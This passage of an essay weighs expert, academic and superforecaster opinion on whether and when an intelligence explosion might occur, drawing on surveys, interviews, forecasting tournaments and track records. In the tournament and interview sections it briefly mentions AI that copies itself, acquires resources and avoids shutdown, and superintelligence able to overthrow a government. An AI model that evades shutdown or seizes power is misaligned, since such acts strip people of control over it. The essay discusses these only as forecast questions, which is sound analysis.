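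No group is expert in the whole question, so the next best option is to split it up. Forecasting an intelligence explosion requires answering at least four smaller questions, and different people are good at each.

Staff at the frontier companies are the best placed to say what AI research consists of and what slows it down, because they do the work every day, at full scale, and see how much of it the newest models can take over. Academics in machine learning understand the methods too, but they usually work with far less computing power, so the bottlenecks they encounter may differ from those in a company.

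Growth economists are experts on how quickly the returns to research diminish, but their evidence comes from human researchers. The most relevant data, on how much AI improves as companies put more effort into its software, is mostly held inside the companies. An economist and a company researcher would judge this question better together than either would alone.

A qualified judgement requires knowing how tasks get automated. Economists know from past technologies that automating most of a job can leave the rest as a bottleneck, and that firms take time to reorganise. Staff at AI companies know which tasks a model can do today and which ones the next model will probably be able to do. Both kinds of knowledge are needed, because a model's ability to do a task in a test doesn't determine how soon a research team will hand the task over.

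Superforecasters have the best evidence of skill at turning all this into a probability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines them as people who came in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on a public platform for geopolitical questions. They have had hundreds of opportunities to learn what a 70 per cent chance feels like. Specialist AI forecasters often have less of a track record, but they are the only group that works on all four questions at once.

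A small calculation shows why competence in one part isn't enough. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all of AI research by some date. If so, they give a 50 per cent chance that extra research effort still brings enough progress to keep things accelerating, and if that is also true, a 70 per cent chance that a shortage of chips doesn't prevent an explosion. The overall chance is then

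0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28

or 28 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general. A company researcher who somehow knew for certain that AI would be able to do the research could raise the answer only to 35 per cent. If the same researcher guessed badly about returns and said 10 per cent where the right figure was 50, the answer would fall from 35 per cent to 7. Excellent knowledge of one part can't make up for a bad guess about another.

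*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2018) describes how capable people get into this position. Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it didn't work, he accused them of fraud. Trespassing is hard to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. The timing and size of an intelligence explosion are hybridized questions, so almost everyone who answers them confidently is trespassing in at least one field.

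Someone can lack another field's evidence, its skills, or both. An economist can look up an AI model's test score but may not be able to tell whether the model had seen the questions in training. An engineer at an AI company may know enough economics to understand a growth model but never have seen the data behind it. A superforecaster new to AI may lack both and have to rely on skill with probabilities.

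Ballantyne reviews experiments and finds that intelligence and good habits of thought often don't carry over from one field to another, although people usually assume they do when they judge questions outside their own. Children in Brazil who did sums correctly while selling corn and peanuts in the street couldn't solve similar ones on paper at school. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. Researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters gave a number, and one boy explained that he had added because that is what you do in problems like this. Adults make similar mistakes. A forecaster who answers every question by looking up how often similar things have happened may do the same with an intelligence explosion, and an engineer who has watched a curve rise for five years may simply extend it.

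Ballantyne advises trespassers to become competent in the other field, answer only the narrower questions they are qualified for, or work with someone who has the missing expertise. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers have a good defence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if the trespassers also know how and to whom to defer. Machine-learning researchers reviewed Karnofsky's source on the cost of training AI, and economists reviewed his source on explosive growth, which is something like Ballantyne's third suggestion. These reviews protect each part of the argument from elementary mistakes, but they give less protection to the step that combines the parts, because no reviewer is an expert on the combination.

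### Choosing between rival experts

Qualified people disagree even on a single part of the question. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks what a novice can do when two apparent experts contradict each other and the novice has no useful opinion of their own. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

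A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but can notice whether the expert answers objections. If one expert replies to every objection and the other doesn't answer the best ones, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that polish can mislead novices, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are. Written exchanges are therefore better than podcasts for judging a dispute about AI. A reader can check whether someone who expects an explosion has answered the objection that experiments need scarce chips, and whether a sceptic has explained why AI that writes most of a laboratory's code won't speed up its research much.

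The value of agreement depends on how people came to agree. Goldman shows this with a little probability. Let H be the claim that an explosion is coming, X the event that one expert believes it, and Y the event that a second expert does. Hearing both should multiply a listener's odds on H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first ratio measures how much evidence the first expert's opinion provides, and the second measures how much the other expert's opinion adds. Suppose the first expert is three times as likely to expect an explosion if one is coming as if one isn't. A listener who started at 50 per cent should move to 75. If a second expert is just as good and reached the same view separately, the listener should go to 90. But if the second expert would follow the first whether or not the first was right, the second ratio is 1, and the listener should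 stay at 75, however many such followers there are.

Someone who copies an expert's true and false beliefs equally often adds no evidence, even if they copy only 40 per cent of them. But people who check a view before they repeat it do add evidence, as Lackey pointed out. Many people with short timelines have read the same few scenarios and essays, so how much evidence their agreement adds depends on what each of them checked.

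Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who award them confirm that someone has mastered what the field considers its basic facts and methods. Credentials are therefore weak evidence that someone can judge whether there will be an intelligence explosion. A doctorate in machine learning shows skill in that field, and a prize for work on neural networks is stronger evidence of the same skill. The title of superforecaster shows accuracy on questions that were mostly about geopolitics. No institution certifies people in forecasting intelligence explosions, and none can yet tell who is good at it.

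Track records may be the best evidence. Novices can sometimes check them without expertise because, as Goldman points out, a claim can be beyond a novice at one time and obvious at another. In 2000, hardly anybody could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can find out by looking up. AI forecasts become checkable too, if they are specific enough. According to Forethought's essay on timelines, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. By about December 2027, a non-specialist will be able to form a reasonable opinion of that prediction, though people will disagree about what counts as "almost all".

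Goldman adds that a correct answer counts for more when there were many possible answers, because luck is then a poor explanation. Predicting an AI's test score to within two points a year ahead is therefore far more impressive than predicting that AI will get better. But because expertise is fractionated, a good record on test scores should raise one's trust in a forecaster's predictions about test scores more than in their judgement about whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

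### Three reasons to discount a group

Goldman's remaining kind of evidence, interests and biases, is the one people use most often to dismiss the AI companies. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may arise because companies pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well, but it is large enough to take seriously.

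AI company staff who own shares gain if investors believe that very powerful AI is close. They also gain if governments believe it is manageable. So financial interest probably leads them to give earlier dates for it in public, and could lead them to either overstate or understate its dangers. A sensible reader would discount their general claims about the future most, specific facts that outsiders can check only a little, and statements that could cost the company money least. Ignoring company staff altogether would discard the best evidence about how AI research is changing.

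Self-selection is a subtler problem, and it affects even staff who own no shares. People who expect AI to transform the world soon have more reason to join an AI company than people who expect little from it, so staff would be unusually convinced even if nothing they saw at work supported the belief. In Goldman's terms, their agreement is nearly as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. The views they held when they joined therefore provide little inside information. Changes since then provide more, for example if sceptics become convinced after a year of working with the company's newest models, or if believers lose confidence.

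Academics have the opposite incentive. A professor who wrongly predicts an intelligence explosion looks foolish, while one who says nothing, or says that the evidence is insufficient, loses little reputation if one happens. This caution helps keep false claims out of journals, but a reader who has to plan needs a best estimate, and a lack of good evidence that an explosion will happen doesn't by itself mean that it probably won't. Researchers who expect fast progress also have good reasons to leave universities for companies with more computing power, which may explain some of the split between company and university researchers found in interviews.

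Vague reluctance deserves less weight, but some academic doubt is more than caution. A professor who names the step where the feedback loop should fail, and says what result would change their mind, has risked being proved wrong and deserves as much weight as a company researcher who does the same.

Generalist forecasters have fewer financial ties to the answer and more practice with probabilities, but often don't know much about AI. Ballantyne explains that advice such as "consider both sides" or "think of other explanations" only works for someone who knows enough to say what the other side or explanation might be. Even a careful superforecaster can't properly weigh recursive self-improvement without having heard a good argument for it.

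This is the easiest of the three weaknesses to fix, because a forecaster can learn about AI more easily than a company employee can give up an interest in the outcome. It is also the easiest to check, by reading the forecaster's written reasons. If they deal with how AI research works and what might slow it down, the forecaster has relevant knowledge to apply general forecasting skill to. If the reasons would fit any new technology equally well, the forecast is little more than an estimate of how often dramatic predictions come true, which is useful but can be looked up without a superforecaster.

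## What do the experts say, and do they agree?

Few AI experts rule out an intelligence explosion, but they disagree widely about how likely one is and when it might start. The dates they give depend heavily on how the question is worded. Their agreement that an explosion is possible is fairly new.

### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term effects of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. They conferred for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975.

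*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" among the panellists about an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity". One subgroup suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were. The report gives no vote or probability and doesn't specify which step of Good's argument the panel doubted, though it mentions that AI scientists found their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Some panellists wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, so the sceptics may not all have doubted the same thing.

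Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist, chaired the panel with Horvitz. In the slides for *Intelligence Explosion*, he said that five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

Horvitz later co-authored *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that the possibility deserves serious attention and that governments should prepare for it. The other 21 authors include Sheila McIlraith, who was also on the 2009 panel, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

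The advice has changed more clearly than the forecast. Someone who thought an explosion unlikely in 2009 could still think so and sign the 2026 paper, because even a 10 per cent chance of something so consequential would justify preparing. We also can't infer the other 23 panellists' views from two signatures.

### What the surveys of researchers found

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed several groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The median estimates for superintelligence were a 10 per cent chance within two years of that point and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. So most of these experts expected machines to surpass people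 eventually, but not suddenly.

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that writes to people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. It contacted researchers from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from six venues in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 results. The table gives the dates by which the respondents' combined forecast reaches a 50 per cent chance. The last column shows how many respondents gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

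| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Machines can do all tasks | Machines can do all occupations | Explosion argument at least an even bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 54% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 53% |

These surveys are out of date, since even the 2023 respondents answered before AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies. But they are still the largest set of answers to a direct question about the feedback loop.

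AI Impacts put the argument to some respondents roughly as follows. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. In less than five years, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. In 2023, 9 per cent of those asked thought the argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct, and 20 per cent thought it "likely". Another 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, 24 per cent said "unlikely" and 23 per cent said "quite unlikely".

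Researchers were therefore split on whether very capable AI would set off an intelligence explosion, with somewhat more doubters than believers. That split had hardly changed since 2016, even though their aggregate forecast for when machines could do all tasks moved 14 years earlier over the same seven years.

The question is about technology as a whole, so someone who expects AI research to speed up dramatically while factories and clinical trials continue at their usual pace could answer "unlikely" and still expect an intelligence explosion. The question is also conditional on AI doing nearly all the research, so the answers aren't estimates of the chance that an explosion will happen.

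The low response rate is another weakness, because about 85 per cent of the people contacted in 2023 didn't reply. Grace and colleagues looked for bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, which suggests that, say, junior and senior researchers were fairly represented. But people who found the subject silly may still have been less likely to reply.

### How the wording moves the date by decades

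The 2023 survey forecast that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The 69-year gap is about five times as large as the change in the all-tasks date between the 2016 and 2023 surveys.

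Different people answered the two versions, so nobody had to reconcile the contradictory answers. People given the occupation version considered particular jobs first, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then had to think about which job would be the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest case may have led them to give later dates. AI Impacts also asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50 per cent, and others for the chance by a given year. The second group's answers implied later dates.

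In 2024 Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers. Each respondent gave only three points, such as the years for a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski showed that both steps involve judgement calls. He also found that people quoted the all-tasks date far more often than the all-occupations date, which made the experts look more confident of early automation than they were. He merged the two questions into one forecast, with a midpoint in the second half of this century, and showed how widely the individual forecasts spread around it.

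Merging the answers stops people from quoting whichever date they prefer, but it doesn't show which of the two dates the researchers believed. They probably believed neither, because if a change of wording can move a group's forecast by 69 years, most of its members can't have had a settled forecast. The claim that "experts expect human-level AI in 2047" is therefore very weak evidence about the date.

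### The standing panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a better guide to current opinion, because the institute questions the same people repeatedly. In the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Under the fairly strict definition used, the AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

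The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but that leaves out the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Putting the two answers together gives a chance by 2050 of about

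0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 per cent. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent in the late 2050s. This is only approximate, because the medians of two questions needn't belong to the same person.

The definition also requires the AI to be commercially available. If an explosion started with models a company used only internally, the resulting AI wouldn't count as AGI until the company started selling it.

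The panel's forecasts of AI's impact have risen. In the summer of 2025 and again in 2026, it forecast AI's impact by 2040 on the "Technological Richter Scale", on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2026 the experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10. AI could matter as much as agriculture without speeding up its own development, so this isn't a forecast of an intelligence explosion. But the experts don't regard AI as an ordinary technology if they see such a large chance of that much change within 14 years.

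An earlier result is more relevant to an intelligence explosion. The institute described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, among other feats. On average, the experts predicted that 23 per cent of panellists would choose this scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute at first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The two can be very different, because an expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects some colleagues to exaggerate it, could also answer 23 per cent.

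Medians also hide how much the panellists differ. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that disagreement between experts accounts for about half the variation in the forecasts. It also reports that most forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 33 per cent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent. A model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave similar numbers often had quite different reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and the boom in data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to earn companies far more money without extra staff.

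As groups, though, experts and superforecasters are usually close. Where they differed in late 2025, experts tended to expect more progress. But in spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. So for someone deciding whom to trust, the choice of individuals matters more than the choice between the panel's experts and its superforecasters.

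### What researchers say in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers for their reasons. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

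Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most thought it would amplify all the other risks, and many feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

This doesn't mean that 20 of the 25 expected an explosion, because people can consider something the worst risk without expecting it to happen. In 16 of the interviews, the researcher expressed some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds.

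Seventeen participants described a similar path to automated research. AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research projects under human direction, and finally run whole projects alone. They disagreed about how hard the last stage would be. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with them to be harder. Two thought AI would easily produce ideas but struggle to tell which were good. A PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even people with decades of experience find it hard to pick out the important ones. Eleven brought up limits on computing power, and five brought up data.

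The researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path from steady improvement to automated research. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. There were exceptions, including a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a PhD student's work. People from non-profits and other parts of industry also mostly saw major obstacles, so the divide is more between the frontier companies and everyone else than between business and universities.

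One explanation is that company staff know more. A participant who had worked at a frontier company said people inside had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Another is that companies and universities have different cultures. Company staff said they discussed recursive improvement regularly and their leaders encouraged it, while a PhD student said that raising it at a university risked being seen as "a bit of a crackpot". Participants also mentioned self-selection and the companies' need to impress investors.

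The former company staff might help separate these explanations, because they have seen the work from inside but no longer have the same colleagues or employer. The four of them had mixed views, which suggests that inside experience doesn't convince everyone, though such a small group is weak evidence at most.

Opinion also varied by country. Participants who knew the Chinese AI community reported widespread scepticism there, and a professor from China said Chinese companies were more interested in making money from applications. Some Europeans described similar doubts. A reader who follows only the Silicon Valley debate may therefore overestimate how many researchers expect an explosion.

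Participants agreed more about secrecy. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the best AI systems for coding and research to themselves. If so, an explosion could be well under way before any system met the forecasting panel's definition of AGI. Participants were split on whether governments should set "red lines" that trigger a strong response, but almost all favoured more transparency.

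Field and colleagues also asked what would change people's minds. One professor said 10,000 lines of entirely correct code would, and a company researcher was waiting for AI to handle tasks that take a person 40 hours. A year later, Chan and colleagues reported that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. The sceptics among the 25 might answer differently now, and asking the same people again would be a good way to find out whether the evidence is bringing the two sides together.

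The study's sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues found participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, related workshops, and personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme in AI alignment. They deliberately looked for people who disagreed with one another, but someone who had never taken the subject seriously was still unlikely to be invited or to accept. The figure of 20 out of 25 is therefore probably higher than it would be among AI researchers in general. Field alone drew up the categories for analysing the interviews, so no second reader checked them, and the AI model Claude sorted people's positions for the charts. The contrast between companies and universities is based on only seven and nine people, so two or three different interviewees could have changed it noticeably.

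### Does argument close the gaps?

If experts disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 in an "adversarial collaboration". For eight weeks, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, discussed how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe by 2100. This is a different question from whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

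The concerned group's median fell from 25 per cent to 20, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 per cent to 0.12. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. The best one they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

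Part of the disagreement was about timing. Over a thousand years, instead of by the end of the century, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of some terrible outcome from AI, and the concerned group gave 40. The sceptics mostly expected slower change, so the two groups disagreed about the speed of AI progress as well as its dangers. But the sceptics' 0.12 per cent shouldn't be used as a forecast about an explosion, because a person can expect one and think it will go well.

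Specialists now disagree much less about the explosion itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. By Patel's summary, Erdil gives this about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo more than 50, though Erdil himself said 10 to 20 per cent over the next three years.

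Odds make it easier to compare this gap with the one over existential risk. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 50 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 1. To move Erdil from 20 to 50 per cent, evidence would have to be four times as likely to turn up if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. If he started at 10 per cent, it would have to be nine times as likely. Moving the sceptics from their final 0.12 per cent on existential risk to the concerned group's 20 per cent would take evidence about 200 times as likely to turn up if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

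Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their estimates weren't hugely different and that society needs a plan under either one. They mainly disagree about whether better software would be enough for an intelligence explosion. Erdil doubts that AI systems could fit ten years of progress into six months by continuing to find more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will probably accelerate a lot after that.

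It's hard to say how much of this convergence came from argument. Erdil's earlier interview with Patel, in 2025, has a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", and his median for full automation is now 2040. AI improved greatly in between, so he may have been responding to that progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel attributes his own change of mind to three months of debating people and watching AI's progress in areas where a computer can check the answers. Patel is a well-informed interviewer, not a researcher, so his change of mind is better evidence that the arguments persuade people than that they are right.

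Other specialists' estimates from the same month are also high, but they are for different events. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), Patel reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that by the end of 2027 AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks this unlikely and explains why new evidence may not settle the matter. Recent measurements of faster progress inside an AI company are evidence about whether AI can automate AI research. Many people with long timelines doubt a later step, from AI that is superhuman at AI research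 to AI that is superhuman at everything. They think this step needs data from outside the field, so even complete success at automating AI research wouldn't refute them.

Erdil and Kokotajlo also made testable predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

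## Whose past forecasts about AI came true?

It is too early to check Erdil's and Kokotajlo's predictions for 2027, but we can check many older forecasts about AI. Since about 2021, people who expected fast progress have mostly been more accurate than people who expected slow progress. For decades before that, forecasters who expected human-level AI soon were wrong.

### Political experts and superforecasters

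Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) studied tens of thousands of political forecasts by 284 experts. Crude rules that extended recent trends did better than the experts. Tetlock also found that an expert's style of thinking mattered more than their credentials. "Hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big theory, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Armstrong and Sotala cite him when they list contact with evidence and a lack of theoretical rigidity as good signs in an expert. The debate about an intelligence explosion has hedgehogs on both sides, since people can base their whole view on either Good's loop or the long history of AI hype.

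Tetlock and his colleagues found the first superforecasters in later tournaments. Organisers compare forecasters using the Brier score, which increases with the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, so lower is better. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters' pooled forecasts scored 0.146 and ordinary forecasters' scored 0.195. But tournament questions have clear definitions and early answers, which questions about an intelligence explosion usually lack.

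### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the person gave a range. Experts in AI or related fields made 62 of the 95, and journalists, writers and other amateurs made the other 33.

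The experts disagreed widely, with gaps of fifty years between their dates. A common prediction was that AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39 per cent). Armstrong and Sotala took this similarity as a strong hint that experts and amateurs arrived at their dates in much the same way. They also tested the joke that AI researchers always expect AI just in time to save them from death. The predictions didn't fit this pattern. Of 55 made by people whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

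None of this shows who was more accurate. By 2012 only 15 of the predictions had passed their date, and all 15 had failed, as they had to, because human-level AI didn't exist yet. Accuracy also depends on when a forecast was made. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 1970 meant 1990 and was clearly wrong, but the same forecast made in 2010 meant 2030 and now looks quite possible.

Armstrong and Sotala accept that the experts may have been more accurate than the amateurs. They advise attaching much more uncertainty to any date for AI, and the fifty-year gaps justify that whoever turns out to be right.

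### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters get feedback sooner if they predict specific milestones or test scores. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers with what had happened by 2023, and concludes that the researchers judged the overall pace "just right". Other forecasts from those years were less accurate. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional superforecasters to predict scores on two hard tests for AI. Progress exceeded their forecasts, and did so again in his follow-up contest for 2023. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

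The largest comparison of superforecasters and experts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online with others of their own type. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone argued and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and could win money for good forecasts and persuasive explanations.

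By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including four on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. "Domain experts" here means experts answering questions in their own field.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
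|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which both groups had thought unlikely. The experts were less wrong than the other group on all four questions, whereas experts did worse in Steinhardt's contests.

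The same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so as evidence for trusting the experts on AI progress, they are much closer to one result than to four. The olympiad result was 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7, times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but that overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent tests.

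On climate technology, however, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts had expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters had expected 0.32 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts had expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI.

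Across the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend. This resembles Tetlock's 2005 result. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Pooling the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

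The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range views to trust. It found no relationship between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including those on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the domain experts 9 per cent.

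The experts weren't a typical sample of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts' better forecasts on AI may therefore be more informative about people who already took fast AI progress seriously than about AI scientists in general.

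### Eighteen months of fast progress

By October 2026, many more forecasts could be checked. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

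Todd sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where he was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most members. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI had solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23 per cent on a hard programming test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

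His worst forecast was about mathematics. He gave a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by December 2027. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. The experts had done no better. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a result was about 2054. Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, was one of the few who predicted the wave of mathematical results, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

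Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, which may have been too optimistic. He and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

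Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also mistook the early part of a curve for a straight line. For example, a test score that doubles every period goes from 2 per cent to 4, 8, 16 and 32. Someone who sees it go from 2 to 4 and adds two more points each period will predict 10 per cent instead of 32.

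Any forecaster can learn from the second mistake. The first is harder to judge because the faster trend did last, so anyone who assumed it would now looks like an excellent forecaster, whether or not their reasons were good. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had publicly argued in March 2025 that very powerful AI might arrive by 2030. Admitting his own misses makes the scoring more credible, but all 18 months fall within a single period of fast progress.

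### Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*

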